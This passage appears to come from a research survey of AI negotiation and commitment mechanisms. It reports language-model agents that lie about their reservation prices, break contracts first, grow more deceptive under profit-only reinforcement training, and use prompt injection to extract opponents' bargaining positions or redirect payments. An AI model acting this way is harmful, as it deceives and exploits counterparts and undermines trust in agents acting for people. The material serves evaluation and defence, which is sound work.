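An agent that has to infer its counterpart's rule from a few moves will often guess wrong. If a developer publishes an agent's code, a counterpart can instead check in advance how the agent will respond. The developer can also make the agent's behaviour depend on the counterpart's code. An agent might also prove a fact, such as its reservation price, where a human negotiator could only assert it. These abilities address the two causes of costly conflict that Clifton took from Fearon's theory of war: private information that parties have reasons to misstate, and the inability to commit.

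Moshe Tennenholtz gave a simple example in 2004. Two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each submit a program that can read the other's code. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used earlier, if both players submit this program, they earn 3 points each. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch.

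### Disclosing only to those who will not exploit it

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends this idea to private information. In its motivating example, Country 1 proposes a split of disputed territory, and the two countries fight if Country 2 refuses. Suppose the territory is worth 1, fighting costs each side 0.1, and Country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. A strong Country 2 then accepts no less than 0.7, and a weak one no less than 0.3. If Country 1 thinks the probability of a strong army is below 2/3, it does better on average by offering 0.3 and risking war. If Country 2 is strong, it refuses, and they fight a war that both would have avoided if Country 1 had known its strength.

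Country 2 could invite inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could attack. If that attack would lower Country 2's payoff by 0.3, admitting them could leave it with 0.4, compared with an average of 0.7 from fighting. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out. It could safely admit them if Country 1 first bound itself not to attack.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each player learns its type and then chooses a commitment device. The device determines the player's action and which other players it reveals the player's type to, and both can depend on the other players' devices. A device can withhold the type but cannot misreport it.

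Their main theorem is that payoffs are possible in equilibrium if and only if they are feasible and each type of each player expects at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it while hiding their own types. To reach such payoffs, each player chooses a device that reveals the player's type and plays the player's part if all the other devices match. If one player chooses a different device, the other devices keep their players' types hidden from that player and punish it.

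Without verified disclosure, the payoffs would also have to give every type a reason to report honestly. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem depends on that requirement, which doesn't apply here because nobody relies on unverified reports. In the sale, the worst punishment is a refusal to trade, which leaves the other side with zero. The two sides can therefore split every positive surplus evenly in equilibrium, and together they gain the full average surplus of 16.7 cents, compared with 14.1 cents from sealed offers.

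The assumptions are demanding. The players must share a common prior and be able to read one another's devices, prove their types and see a common random signal. They must also settle on the same equilibrium. Never trading is also an equilibrium, because if both devices refuse every deal, neither side can gain by changing its own.

Devices that cooperate only with exact matches would be impractical for rival firms. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore design a program that simulates the other programs and checks whether they disclose and cooperate. Programs that simulate each other could run forever, so with a small probability ε each one cooperates without checking. The shared signal makes all copies do so together. The most a player can gain by deviating is *u* × ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 0.01 and the largest payoff is $1.00, that is about 2 cents.

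### Which sellers would reveal their limits

Suppose both sides in the sale can prove their limits and then split the surplus evenly. As before, let *c* be the seller's limit in dollars above $1.00, and let the buyer's limit be equally likely to fall anywhere from $1.00 to $2.00. If both reveal their limits, the seller's expected gain is

(1 − c)²/4

In the linear equilibrium of the sealed-offer game, the same seller expects

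(3/4 − c)²/2

for *c* up to 3/4, and nothing above that. The second amount is larger when *c* is below about 0.146. Revealing raises the average surplus, but sellers with limits below about $1.15 lose by it. These are 15 per cent of all sellers, and they are the ones with the most surplus to offer. Under sealed offers, they benefit because buyers bid as if facing a typical seller, whose limit is higher. By symmetry, buyers with limits above about $1.85 also lose.

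A larger share would persuade these sellers to take part. A seller with a limit of $1.00 needs at least 9/16 of the surplus to do as well as it did under sealed offers. But a buyer with a limit of $2.00 also needs 9/16, so no fixed split satisfies both.

A more careful rule can. The two sides prove their limits, and if their sealed offers would have led to a sale, they trade at the price those offers would have produced. Otherwise, they split the surplus evenly. Every type then gets its old expected gain plus half of any surplus it would have lost because the offers failed to produce a sale. The table shows the seller's expected gain in cents.

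| Seller's limit | Sealed offers | Reveal and split evenly | Reveal and keep the old price where there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 28.1 | 25.0 | 29.7 |
| $1.25 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| $1.50 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| $1.80 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average over all sellers | 7.0 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

This rule requires the two sides to agree on which equilibrium they would otherwise have played, and the sealed-offer game has many.

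Conditional disclosure instead changes what happens to a seller that stays silent. If the buyer's device refuses to trade with anyone who hides a limit, a seller with a limit of $1.00 gains 25 cents by revealing it and nothing by hiding it, so it discloses the limit. The condition also protects whichever side would otherwise disclose first, since a seller that proved its limit to a silent buyer might be offered only a cent more. This works only if the buyer is firmly committed to refusing profitable trades. Otherwise, the seller could hide its limit and expect the buyer to trade anyway.

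### Whether silence would give a seller away

An older argument suggests that such a threat may be unnecessary. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that people tend to disclose private information they can prove, a result known as unraveling. Sellers with high limits have the most to gain from proving them, because the proof justifies a higher price. Once they do, buyers infer that a silent seller's limit is lower than average. That gives sellers with the next-highest limits a reason to prove theirs, and so on until only those with the lowest limits have nothing to gain from proof.

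In the sale, the low-limit seller loses its advantage once buyers draw this inference. If buyers know that a silent seller's limit is $1.00 but keep their own limits private, the seller's best asking price is $1.50. Half of all buyers can pay that, so the seller earns an average of 25 cents, the same as if it had revealed its limit.

However, DiGiovanni and Clifton cite work showing that unraveling may fail when disclosure is costly or when others are unsure whether a party can prove anything. If few selling agents can prove their limits, silence is weak evidence of a low limit, and low-limit sellers can keep most of their advantage. Country 2, by contrast, stays silent because the evidence of its strength would also expose its weak point.

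### Improving a game without predicting it

Parties who disagree about how a negotiation would go may also disagree about whether a proposed deal improves on it. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem by changing how agents play so that nobody ends up worse off, whatever the agents would have done without the change. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert.

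Each country's representative can demand the desert or give way, and by default each backs that choice with an army. If both demand the desert, they fight. The countries could instead instruct their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to choose as if both demanding the desert were still as bad as war.

| Representatives' choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the representatives are told to use | What the countries actually get |
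|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Country 1 demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same choices, whatever those are. The only difference is that a clash no longer causes a war. Each country's instruction must apply only if the other gives the same one, because a country with an army could easily defeat an unarmed one.

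The argument assumes that representatives never use a strategy that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is plausible for a careful reasoner but less so for a trained network, which might respond to the word "army" as well as to the payoffs. A developer would have to test whether it holds.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) use programs that renegotiate. For example, two AI assistants might have to choose one of three meeting times, worth (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1) to their principals. If they choose different times, as they will if each insists on its own principal's favourite, the meeting fails and both principals get nothing. A renegotiating program first works out what both programs would do by default. If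 the result is wasteful and both programs name the same improvement, such as the third time, they switch to it. Otherwise they keep to their defaults.

The programs might name different improvements, so a later version lets each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes that depends on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players have no reason to refuse each other a minimum payoff, as long as they believe that others won't punish them for offering it. Each player's minimum is the lowest payoff it receives in any Pareto-optimal outcome.

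In the B-or-S game, the Pareto-optimal outcomes are (4, 1), (2, 2) and the lotteries between them, so the floor is (2, 1), much better than the zero that two inflexible agents would get. But in the sale, the seller's worst Pareto-optimal outcome is a price of $1.00 and the buyer's is $2.00. Each gains nothing at its floor, so the guarantee doesn't protect either agent in a dispute purely over money.

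### Adding payments and outside buyers

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments between the players. Their method can be applied to the B-or-S game. The players choose B or S as before, but their choices now only determine which payoffs they will arrange through binding commitments:

| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
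|---|---|---|
| Both B | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Both S | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Mismatch | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

Player 1's new payoff is always half of its old payoff plus 2, and Player 2's is unchanged, so the incentives keep the same structure. For example, if both choose S, they actually play B, and Player 1 pays Player 2 one unit.

The arrangement has two drawbacks. All the gains go to Player 1, and after a mismatch the players must deliberately waste 3 of the 5 units they could have had. If they kept those units, a mismatch would become more attractive and the game would change.

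Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose selling this waste to an outsider. The players commit to playing B in every case and use payments to recreate their original payoffs. The outsider receives the rest, which is 5 units after a mismatch, 1 after both choose S and nothing after both choose B. If the outsider expects each player to choose at random, this claim is worth 2.75 units on average. The players can sell it beforehand and divide the money. The outsider must not influence the players' choices, and the players must not learn the sale price until they have chosen, because the price would reveal what the outsider expects.

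In randomly generated two-player games with three to nine actions per player (50,000 games of each size), allowing payments made safe improvements substantially more common and more valuable. Payments also made it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to adopt, since a payment can move gains from one player to the other.

### Training agents to write contracts

Contracts can change incentives more simply. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) defines a formal contract as a set of payments that depend on what agents do. One agent proposes the contract, and it takes effect only if every agent accepts. Agents can still take any action, but the payments happen automatically.

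Suppose a contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires a player who defects to pay 1.5 points to one who cooperates. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 2.5 points instead of 4, which is less than the 3 earned by cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 1.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 earned by defecting, so cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other player does. Both players prefer to sign because they expect 3 points each with the contract and 1 each without it.

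Christoffersen and colleagues prove that when agents can observe everything and write sufficiently detailed contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the largest possible total payoff. But the proposer keeps the entire gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could demand 2 points for signing, which would leave it with 5 points and the other player with 1, the same as the other player would get without a contract. The result can fail if more than one agent may propose contracts.

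The theorem doesn't cover private information. A proposer that doesn't know what others will accept may ask for too much. It faces the same kind of choice as the seller who must ask either $2.00 or $1.30.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. In one game, agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and a contract pays for each piece of waste removed. Standard reinforcement learning reached the best total reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma but struggled with the river game with more agents. Proposers had to choose contracts before anyone had learned to respond to them well. The researchers therefore trained the agents in two stages. Agents first practised under randomly chosen contracts, then learned which contracts to propose and accept. In the more complex games, this matched or beat training all agents as a single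 controller in almost every case. However, the researchers designed each type of contract by hand, and the agents mostly learned how large the payment should be.

### Language models that propose their own terms

Language models can write the terms themselves. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several mechanisms for supporting cooperation in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. They told six models to maximise their own points. For contracts and mediators, each model made a proposal, the models voted, and each then decided whether to accept the winning one. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates.

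| Mechanism | Average across all models | After better-scoring models become more common |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners, with their past play visible | 0.23–0.32 | n/a |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator that acts for those who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| A contract with automatic payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, each of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, but the models used some much better than others. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Contracts did better than mediators at first, mainly because two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. The second column shows that cooperation can survive selfish competition among models if the rules reward cooperation.

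These games have no private information and a clear cooperative outcome, so they test whether models can recognise and accept useful terms. They show much less about how models settle disputes over those terms. The payments are also automatic, so nobody can break the contract.

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) removed that protection. A customer and a catering supplier negotiated a contract in ordinary English, then carried it out over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. Only the customer knew how much it valued each dish, and only the supplier knew about its costs, spoilage and delivery losses. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles.

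The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15 per cent of the contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A high deal rate is therefore poor evidence of good bargaining when the parties have to estimate what a contract is worth. The models also did not include clauses for events such as a missed delivery unless the researchers prompted them to.

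Sajja and colleagues tested how well the models keep their word by giving them prepared contracts and a scripted counterpart that complied as long as the model did. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90 per cent of games, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. It earned 366 points on average, while a scripted customer that kept its word earned 344. As suppliers, the three models broke the contract first in 16 to 42 per cent of games. Breaches were about as common when contracts were easier to fulfil, so difficulty does not explain them.

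A buyer may agree to pay $1.50 and then offer $1.10 after delivery. Instructing the models not to break the contract first, or telling them that they would deal with the same party again, cut first breaches to 3–13 per cent. With both prompts together, customers' earnings fell to around the scripted customer's, and suppliers' earnings fell well below the scripted supplier's. A principal who cares only about the next deal would therefore have a reason to omit these instructions, so its counterpart would do better to rely on automatic payments or payment on delivery.

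### Who checks the proof

An agent that publishes its code still has to show that it runs that code. The code may also contain the secret the agent wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's code and report only what they have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents. This would remove the need for a mediator, though the agents would have to trust the box.

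Learned agents' commitments are harder to check because they may be encoded in a neural network's parameters. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. One practical alternative is to keep the commitment outside the network, in a short program that blocks forbidden offers.

A buying agent may be able to prove what limit its principal gave it, but not what the principal would really pay. A principal willing to pay $2.00 could enter a limit of $1.30, and the agent could honestly prove that it was given that limit. The proof verifies only what the principal reported, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite loss returns. Verified disclosure works better for facts with independent evidence, such as a supplier's invoices, a bank balance or a signed offer from a rival buyer.

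Some promises are easier than others to check afterwards. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe improvements that use only such commitments. It gives efficient methods for some cases, but in others even deciding whether an improvement exists is computationally hard.

### Commitments made in haste

The ability to commit can also make conflict worse. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource. Each has a reason to hurry, because the player that commits first in a game like Chicken can force the other to give way. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may lock in their demands before either sees what the other has done. The demands then total 120 per cent, and neither system can back down.

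Agents could avoid being locked into incompatible demands by committing conditionally. Each could demand 60 per cent but add that both will accept a named fallback if their demands are incompatible. This helps only if the agents include the clause from the start, because an early commitment without it may make it impossible to add later. The agenda therefore proposes testing whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones.

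A fallback can also encourage larger demands by making failure less harmful, much as insurance can encourage risk-taking. The agenda considers requiring that an agent demand the same amount whether or not its counterpart accepts the fallback. This may not be enough, because an agent could demand 60 per cent in both cases when it would have demanded only 50 if it had known there would be no fallback. The agenda also acknowledges that the set-based renegotiation program needs reworking, because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which lets a counterpart exploit it. In the sale, the rule that keeps the old price avoids inflated demands by calculating the price from proven limits. If it used each side's actual offers, a seller could ask for more at little risk.

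### Bargaining over which commitment to make

Even when commitments are safe and verifiable, the parties must still choose among them. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem allows an even split of the surplus, but it also allows one that gives the buyer 99 per cent. The disclosure rules for the sale raise the same problem. Sellers with limits below $1.25 prefer the rule that keeps the old price where there was one, while those with limits between $1.25 and $1.75 prefer the even split. A seller that states its preference therefore reveals something about its limit before agreeing to disclose anything.

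The parties can reduce this problem by choosing the rule before they learn their limits, when both rules give each side an average of 8.3 cents. They would still have to stop an agent from withdrawing later.

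## Testing agents against dishonest and hostile counterparts

Most counterparts will offer neither proof of their limits nor a contract that enforces itself. A developer therefore needs to know what happens to an agent when the other side lies, breaks its word, refuses to budge or tries to trick it. The basic test keeps the agent and both sides' true limits the same and changes only the counterpart's behaviour. Whatever the agent loses, compared with its results against an honest counterpart, is the cost of that behaviour. A thorough tester would try counterparts that:

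- make false claims about their limits or preferences
- agree to terms and then break them
- hold out for extreme terms, even at the risk of deadlock
- send messages meant to manipulate the agent

The Automated Negotiation League (2026), a programming contest, may become a source of deceptive opponents for testing agents. Entrants build agents that mislead the other side, and the contest rewards both the agreement they reach and how well they deceive.

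### How a lie changes the agreement

Agents can gain by lying when a bargaining solution is calculated from the preferences they report, as in the earlier example of a buyer that understated its limit. Under an even split, a seller can gain by overstating its limit. If a seller with a limit of $1.00 convinces a buyer with a limit of $2.00 that it needs $1.50, the price rises from $1.50 to $1.75. The sale still goes through, so a tester who looked only at the deal rate would not notice the lie.

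A seller that doesn't know the buyer's limit risks losing the sale if it lies about its own. If buyers are honest and their limits are spread evenly from $1.00 to $2.00, the seller does best to claim a limit of about $1.33. Its average gain rises from 25 to 33 cents, while the buyers' average gain falls from 25 to 11 cents and a third of the sales fail.

When there are several items to divide, lies about preferences can waste value even if the parties always agree. In the earlier example with one book, two hats and three balls, the Nash solution gives Player 1 the hats, worth 6 points, and Player 2 everything else, worth 10. Player 1's true values are 1 for the book, 3 for each hat and 1 for each ball. Suppose it reports 2, 1 and 2 instead. The two hats are then worth only 2 points under its reported values, and the Nash solution for those values adds two balls to its share. Under the true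 values, Player 1 scores 8 and Player 2 scores 6, so the total falls from 16 to 14.

### When only one side knows the other's limit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested how language models lie about their limits and how they respond to such lies. The models played the sealed-offer game described earlier, but with up to six rounds and a free-form message alongside each offer.

The researchers drew the seller's and buyer's limits from adjacent ranges. For a kilogram of rice, for example, the seller's limit fell between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. They tested four cases, in which both sides knew both limits, only the seller knew both, only the buyer knew both, or each side knew only its own. An agent that did not know the other side's limit knew the range it came from.

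Each of five models bargained with a copy of itself over ten cheap goods, in 80 negotiations per condition. In every condition, at least 97.5 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal. The table shows the seller's advantage, which is the seller's share of the surplus minus the buyer's.

| Model | Both know both limits | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both | Each knows only its own |
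|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.04 | −0.41 | +0.36 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.13 | −0.41 | +0.29 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.08 | −0.33 | +0.25 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.00 | −0.19 | +0.33 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.30 | +0.19 |

With all five models, the side that knew less took more of the surplus. If the surplus were a dollar, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that knew the buyer's limit would get about 29 cents on average, and the uninformed buyer would get about 70.

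Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the opening offers. Uninformed agents opened close to the most favourable limit the other side might have. In about two thirds of negotiations, the other side would have made a loss by accepting their first offer, compared with 5 to 7 per cent when both limits were known. Informed agents opened slightly less aggressively than they did when both sides were informed, and they conceded more.

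Suppose the buyer in the sale knows only that the seller's limit is between $0.50 and $1.50. A typical uninformed buyer would open about a fifth of the way into that range, at $0.70, and a typical informed seller would ask about $1.82. If both then concede at the same pace, they meet at $1.26, well below the even split. The buyer gets a better price because they don't know that the seller cannot accept $0.70. In the experiments, uninformed agents conceded more than they did with full information, but not enough to lose this advantage.

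*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that language models with access to the other side's preferences described those preferences accurately but did not reliably get better deals. The informed side often made the concessions that got it less in return, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers.

### How much the agents lied

A language model, GPT-5.2, read each conversation and rated the agents on two scales from 0 to 4. It knew both true limits.

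| Score | Honesty about one's own limit | Credulity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lies outright | Ignores or questions everything |
| 1 | Misleads without technically lying | Engages but distrusts |
| 2 | Withholds damaging facts without misleading | Weighs claims critically |
| 3 | Mostly open, while pursuing its own interest | Tends to trust |
| 4 | Helps the other side against its own interest | Trusts even against its own interest |

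When only one side was informed, that side's average honesty was between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and role, and the other side's credulity was between 2.25 and 2.69. In one negotiation where each side knew only its own limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller with a limit of $1.32 for a loaf of bread said it could not go below $2.30, and the loaf sold for that price.

To check the judge, the researchers had two models from other companies, Claude Fable 5 and GLM 5.2, rate 640 of the conversations it had rated. GLM 5.2 then rated all 11,760 conversations behind the paper's results. One researcher rated 20 by hand without seeing the models' scores.

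GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2 ranked the 16 experiments almost identically by average honesty, with a rank correlation of 0.979. They agreed less about individual conversations. In the sample of 640, GPT-5.2 rated about 3 per cent of sellers as outright liars, while Claude Fable 5 rated 25 per cent that way. The human rater's scores matched GPT-5.2's on 27 per cent of ratings and Claude Fable 5's on 56 per cent, although the models disagreed on most of the 20 conversations. The scores are therefore good evidence that one group of agents is more honest than another, but weak evidence of how often any agent lies.

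The prices, which do not depend on a judge, suggest that misleading talk did the informed agents little good. Removing the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations raised the average price for informed sellers from 18 per cent of the surplus below the even split to 10 per cent below it. It made no significant difference for informed buyers.

### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its share of the surplus, using a reward that did not account for honesty. They trained it as a buyer against a fixed seller, as a seller against a fixed buyer, and in both roles at once, using two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and CISPO.

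Training the buyer lowered the average price in completed deals by about 45 per cent of the surplus when only the buyer knew both limits, the condition it had trained in. The buyer's honesty fell by about 0.35 points. Training the seller with GRPO raised the price by 35 per cent of the surplus and reduced the seller's honesty by 0.44 points. With CISPO, the price rose by 47 per cent of the surplus and the seller's honesty fell by 0.72 points. The average price with CISPO was slightly above the buyer's limit, so untrained buyers lost money on average in completed deals. That seller's aggressive bargaining also lowered its deal rate by 28 percentage points.

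When one model was trained for profit in both roles against itself, the split favoured the seller and the model closed fewer deals than before training. In one condition, the two sides' combined gains fell from 90 to 83 per cent of the available surplus. The paper's main text gives a loss of up to 14 percentage points for this kind of self-play, but its appendix attributes that figure to the jointly trained seller facing an untrained buyer.

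Removing the messages affected the trained buyer and seller differently. The CISPO buyer lost almost all of its price advantage. The CISPO seller kept its high prices in the deals it still made, but its deal rate fell from 63 to 2.5 per cent when only the buyer knew both limits. Testers should therefore run negotiations both with and without messages.

Someone who reads only the messages can also miss the harm. In one example, the trained seller wrote that it wanted a mutually agreeable deal for a bag of salt and asked $7.00. The bag sold for $6.50, above the buyer's limit of $6.17.

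### What the design leaves open

Because the two ranges never overlap, a profitable deal always exists and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply. The experiment therefore cannot show whether an agent would recognise that no deal is possible and leave. An agent that believes everything it is told also looks better here than it would if some sellers really needed more than the buyer could pay.

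The even split also doesn't predict how rational players would behave, because any price between the two limits is an equilibrium of the one-round game when both limits are known. The theory that favours the informed side covers different protocols, such as take-it-or-leave-it offers. Miceli-Barone and colleagues acknowledge both points and use the even split and the theory only as reference points. Their results show that the models failed to profit from what they knew, but not how far the models fell short of the best possible play. Liang and Xu compare their agents with an equilibrium of the game actually played, in which players agree within two rounds whenever a deal is worthwhile.

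A third limitation, and the most important for a tester, is that each untrained model bargained only with itself, so the results combine the effects of how a model lies and how it responds to the other side's claims. The study therefore does not measure how much a determined liar could take from a given model. Measuring that would require scripted honest and dishonest opponents, which the researchers leave for future work. The pattern may also depend on the model, since Qwen3-8B did not favour the uninformed side before training.

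### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

An early large test of broken promises used the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players negotiate in private before each turn, then all move at the same time, and they are free to break their agreements. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) took agents that could play but not communicate and enabled them to agree on contracts for the next turn, either a peace pact or an exact pair of moves. The agents simulated possible outcomes of each contract and used the Nash bargaining solution to choose among the contracts.

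When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. Later experiments introduced agents that could break the contracts they signed. The stronger version assumed that its partner would keep the contract and looked for the move that best exploited this. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. One kind of agent stopped negotiating with a player that had broken a contract. Another, the sanctioning agent, spent the rest of the game trying to hurt that player. It chose the move with the highest value of

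own chance of winning − contract-breaker's chance of winning

Suppose one move gives a sanctioning agent a 20 per cent chance of winning and the contract-breaker 15 per cent, while another gives them 17 and 5 per cent. The agent chooses the second move because its lead over the contract-breaker is 12 points instead of 5, although the move lowers its own chance by 3 points. When most players were sanctioning agents, contract-breakers won less often than the sanctioning agents did.

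A more careful contract-breaker could still profit a little. The researchers optimised one to wait until breaking a contract would gain it a lot and the other agents were too weak to retaliate. Against six sanctioning agents, it won 1.7 per cent more often than they did when the contracts were peace pacts, and 1.0 per cent more often when they specified exact moves. It kept at least 99.7 per cent of its contracts and usually broke the rest late in the game, around turn 82 of about 101 with peace pacts.

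Sanctions therefore removed most of the gain from breaking promises, but they were not fully stable. Punishing others reduces an agent's own payoff, so an agent that keeps learning may stop doing it and leave it to others. Punishment is also unusually easy in this setting, because every player can see who broke a contract and usually has many turns left to retaliate. By contrast, a buyer may never find out that a seller lied about its limit, and may never meet that seller again.

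Other research on Diplomacy has studied promises made in ordinary language instead of formal contracts. Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, negotiated with human players in English, and its developers tried to make it honest. *AI Deception* (2023) documents broken deals and lies in Cicero's game records.

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used Cicero's estimates of who was winning to detect deceptive proposals before a player acted on them. For each proposal, their program calculates three quantities. The example of the buyer who agrees to $1.50 and then pays $1.10 after the seller has shipped shows how they work:

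| Quantity | Meaning | In the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | What the victim gains by going along if the promise is kept | 50 cents |
| Switch | What the victim loses if the promise is broken | 40 cents |
| Edge | What the deceiver gains when the victim goes along | 90 cents |

A classifier combines these numbers with the text of the message. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages between human players, of which 80 were lies. Of the messages it flagged, 95 per cent were lies, though this figure doesn't count the lies it missed. A small language model that judged the messages directly flagged almost half of them. Even if it caught all 80 lies, it would have wrongly flagged more than 400 honest messages.

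### Ruthless and manipulative agents in a competition

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations* a contest they organised in which both hard bargaining and manipulation appeared. The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote instructions for language-model agents. Over all rounds, 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, each agent met every other agent twice in each of three scenarios: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The scoring covered the value an agent claimed, the value both sides created, the counterpart's satisfaction and how quickly the two sides finished.

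Another language model rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Warm agents did better on average because they reached more deals, although they earned fewer points in completed deals over several issues. Dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they made but reached fewer. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an extreme case, an agent told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Its counterparts walked away so often that it claimed little value overall.

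These are correlations, because the participants chose the instructions themselves, and those who wrote warm agents may have been better at other things. Walking away protected the counterparts only as a group, since an agent that leaves a ruthless opponent gets nothing from that negotiation, even if leaving discourages such opponents in the long run. Even a strong agent can do badly against a stubborn opponent. The profit-trained buyer of Liu and colleagues earned little against a seller that refused almost every offer.

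One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, text that the other model treats as an instruction rather than as part of the conversation, to get opponents to reveal their bargaining positions. It then held out for the best terms they would accept. It ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for counterpart satisfaction, which lowered its place in the competition. Outside the competition, low satisfaction would do little to deter a principal who cares only about one purchase.

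### Manipulation in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, where customers' agents search for businesses, talk to the businesses' agents and pay. Each customer wanted one to three items, such as dishes from a Mexican restaurant, and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. A purchase had value only if it met every requirement. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

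Some businesses put manipulative text in the descriptions that customers' agents read. The researchers compared an honest description with five others, which used false credentials, invented popularity, fear of competitors, weak prompt injection, or strong prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although strong prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. Still, the differences were large enough that a developer should repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes.

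A business could also gain an advantage without deceiving anyone, by replying first. Every model chose the first proposal it received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, and most almost never chose the third. If one seller quickly offers an item at $1.90 and another would have offered it at $1.40 a moment later, an agent that takes the first offer pays 50 cents more than it needed to. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Neither problem would show up in a test with a single counterpart.

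### What each defence costs

Scepticism is the easiest defence to add, since it takes only an instruction or some training. It works well against prompt injection, because honest counterparts rarely need to give the agent instructions, but less well against false claims about limits, because honest counterparts also make claims about their own.

Suppose half of sellers have a limit of $1.00 and half $1.50. A buyer with $2.00 cannot tell them apart, and if it believes what they claim about their limits, all of them will claim $1.50. The table compares three ways the buyer could respond. It assumes that a seller with a limit of $1.50 leaves if the buyer offers exactly $1.50, because the seller would gain nothing from the sale.

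| Response to a claimed limit of $1.50 | Buyer's average gain | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|
| Believe it and pay $1.75 | 25 cents | None |
| Ignore it and offer only $1.50 | 25 cents | 50% |
| Pay $1.75 two times in three, otherwise walk away | 33 cents | 17% |

The buyer gains nothing on average here by ignoring the claim, and it drives away every honest seller with a high limit. Ignoring the claim also fails to discourage lying, because a seller with a limit of $1.00 can lie and still accept $1.50 afterwards. Walking away a third of the time does discourage it. By lying, that seller then earns 75 cents two times in three, an average of 50 cents, which is no better than admitting the truth and trading at $1.50. But honest sellers with high limits lose a third of their sales, and the buyer must be willing to leave a profitable deal. If sellers expect the buyer to come back, they will lie anyway.

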